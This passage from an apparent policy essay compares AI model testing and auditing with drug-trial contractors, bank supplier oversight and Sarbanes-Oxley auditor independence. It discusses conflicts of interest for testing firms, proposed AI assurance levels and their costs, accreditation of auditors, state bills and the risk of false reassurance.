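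The comparison has limits. Drug regulators have detailed rules on consent, records and monitoring, so a contractor knows what duties it is accepting, but there is no equally settled account of how to run a model test properly. A vague duty to "test for dangerous capabilities" would be hard to enforce, and large developers might use it to shift blame onto small firms that could never pay a large fine. An AI version of the rule should therefore start with duties that are easy to check, such as containment and record-keeping, and leave the developer answerable for the release.

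### Banks

In 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' use of third parties. Under the guidance, a bank that hires an outside firm is as responsible for operating safely and obeying the law as if it had done the work itself. The guidance covers planning, choosing a supplier, contracting, monitoring and ending the relationship, and it recommends more rigorous oversight for critical activities.

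If outsourcing reduced a bank's responsibility, it could escape supervision by outsourcing its riskiest work, while its depositors would still bear the losses.

This is the most useful of the three comparisons for a developer today, because the developer can follow the same approach without waiting for a new law. It would put little effort into overseeing a firm that translates test questions and much more into overseeing one that runs hacking tests with the safeguards off. It would also plan in advance how to replace the firm running the hacking tests.

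Bank examiners can inspect a bank and criticise how it manages a supplier, even though the banking guidance is not binding law. They can also examine some suppliers directly. Charnock and colleagues cite the American law on bank examinations as a precedent for on-site assessments of AI companies. No American agency has comparable routine powers over AI developers, so a developer that adopted the guidance on paper but ignored it in practice might not be caught.

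### Financial audits

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a listed American company's accounts from also running that company's internal audit, keeping its books or providing several other services. The company can still outsource its internal audit to a different firm.

Congress passed the law after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also done internal audit work for Enron, and in 2000 earned slightly more from its other services to Enron than from the audit. The American rules on auditor independence are meant partly to stop auditors from checking their own work or acting as the client's management. Large fees for other services weaken independence further, because the auditor has more to lose if it upsets the client.

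### Should a testing firm audit its own tests?

By the same reasoning, a firm that runs a developer's routine tests should not also audit them. The auditor has to check whether the testers followed the specification, graded the transcripts fairly and isolated the network. A firm that had done this work itself would be embarrassed to find a fault. Even an honest firm might repeat its original mistake, because if it still believed a connection was closed, it would have little reason to test it.

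Illinois doesn't clearly forbid a firm from auditing a developer whose models it also tests. The engrossed bill bars an auditor if it or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other. But the bill also lets the developer pay for the audit, so audit fees can't count as a financial interest, and a testing firm could argue that its testing fees don't either. The bill requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, which might amount to a ban because accountants' standards already treat checking one's own work as a threat to independence. It would be better for Illinois to ban the arrangement explicitly before the first audits in 2028.

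The best argument for letting a testing firm also audit the developer is the shortage of firms. A testing firm knows the developer's systems and could start an audit quickly, while a ban might leave the developer with no qualified auditor. A narrow ban would avoid most of this problem by stopping a firm from auditing a developer only while that developer relies on the firm's test results. The firm could still audit other developers.

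American audit rules make an exception for internal audit work if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't form part of the financial audit. Under a similar exception, a firm that only tested refusals in Portuguese might audit how a developer protects its model weights. It should still disclose its testing fees, because the risk of losing them could make the firm more lenient. Using separate teams within one firm is a weaker solution because, although it stops people from checking their own work, the firm still earns both fees.

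If only two firms can do the work, each may end up auditing the other's tests. They could become reluctant to criticise each other, so a third party should occasionally re-run some of the tests.

An auditor should still be able to run its own tests during an audit. The auditor uses those tests to check the developer's claims, whereas the developer uses routine contracted tests as part of the evidence for those claims.

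### How much assurance an audit gives

Two independent audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; questions and answers, some internal documents and staff interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
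| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of logs, incident records, more interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
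| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

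For someone judging contracted tests, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. An auditor at AAL-1 largely accepts what the company says, presumably including what it says about its contractors. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to check that they were done as described, and confirms that the model it examined is the one in use. These checks could expose a contractor's bad scoring, or a company that reported only the contractor's most favorable results.

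The levels also help prevent what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which people examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. A contractor may correctly report that a model failed every task in a biology test. Inferring from this that the company handles biological risk well would be an abstraction error, because that also depends on its safeguards, its security and how its managers respond to bad news.

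### Who would supervise the auditors

Someone has to decide who is fit to carry out audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. In Europe, interface has proposed that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, run an accreditation scheme for evaluators.

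Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a separate body would license independent verification organisations and could withdraw their licences. Each finding would cover only a specified version of a model, use and set of conditions, so a new version would need a fresh review. An organisation could also report that it had too little evidence to decide, which would stop a company from improving its result by withholding information.

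The states are experimenting with several forms of this. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verification organisations, Ohio has a bill for voluntary licences, and Virginia has ordered a study of whether the idea is worth pursuing. A small pilot seems sensible, because the value of a licence depends on the quality of the licensee's testing methods. California can check that an applicant has documented its methods, but documentation doesn't show that a hacking test, for example, is well designed.

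Accreditation would also help developers that only want contracted testing, because they would no longer have to judge each firm's skill from scratch. But an accredited firm that follows a developer's instructions is still a contractor.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most current laws and bills on verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models. They think this could produce a profession that answers developers' questions well but can't help a hospital or an employer decide whether to use a system. They are right about this gap, but their proposal to extend verification to the many organisations that use AI would need far more evaluators than now exist. Starting with a few very large developers is easier to justify while evaluators are scarce.

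### Cost, scarce staff and false reassurance

The direct cost of an audit is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover. A developer just above the $500 million threshold in Illinois would spend at most 0.12% of its revenue on an AAL-1 audit at the estimated price, and about 0.2% on an AAL-2 audit costing $1 million. Two AAL-2 audits a year, which a federal law might require, would cost about 0.4%. Staff time may be a larger expense, particularly if Illinois, Congress and the EU each require the same evidence in a different form. Regulators could reduce that expense by accepting one another's audits where the requirements match. Cost is a much stronger objection for small developers, which is a good reason to keep a revenue threshold.

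The shortage of qualified people is more serious, but how serious depends on how many companies a law covers. If six developers each needed two AAL-2 audits a year, and each audit took a team four months, four teams could do all 12. Those teams would need experts in biology, hacking, machine learning and company governance, and conflict-of-interest rules would bar some firms from auditing some clients. This would be hard to arrange by 2028, but probably possible. It would be impossible by then if the law covered hundreds of companies.

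Firms have little reason to train evaluators if nobody has to buy their work, so waiting for more evaluators before requiring outside assessments may not work. As interface argues, a duty to use outside assessors gives new firms the confidence to enter the market. The European exception for developers that search for an outside assessor and fail to find one is a reasonable compromise, provided the Commission checks that the searches were genuine.

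The hardest objection to answer is that checks can give false reassurance. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years, and its approval probably made investors less careful than they would have been with no auditor. The risk grows when passing has legal value. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The federal discussion draft would protect verification organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a careless one would face less legal risk.

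Supporters reply that clear limits on each finding will help. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to come with a public statement of its scope and limitations. Both are worth doing, but many people will see only that a company passed, just as few investors read the notes to an auditor's opinion.

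Checking the auditors' work directly, as the researchers did with Gujarat's pollution auditors, would help more. An AI oversight body could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests and publish how often the results differed. It could also publish how often each auditor reached an unfavourable or inconclusive finding. An auditor that had examined 20 models and never found anything wrong would then be expected to explain why.
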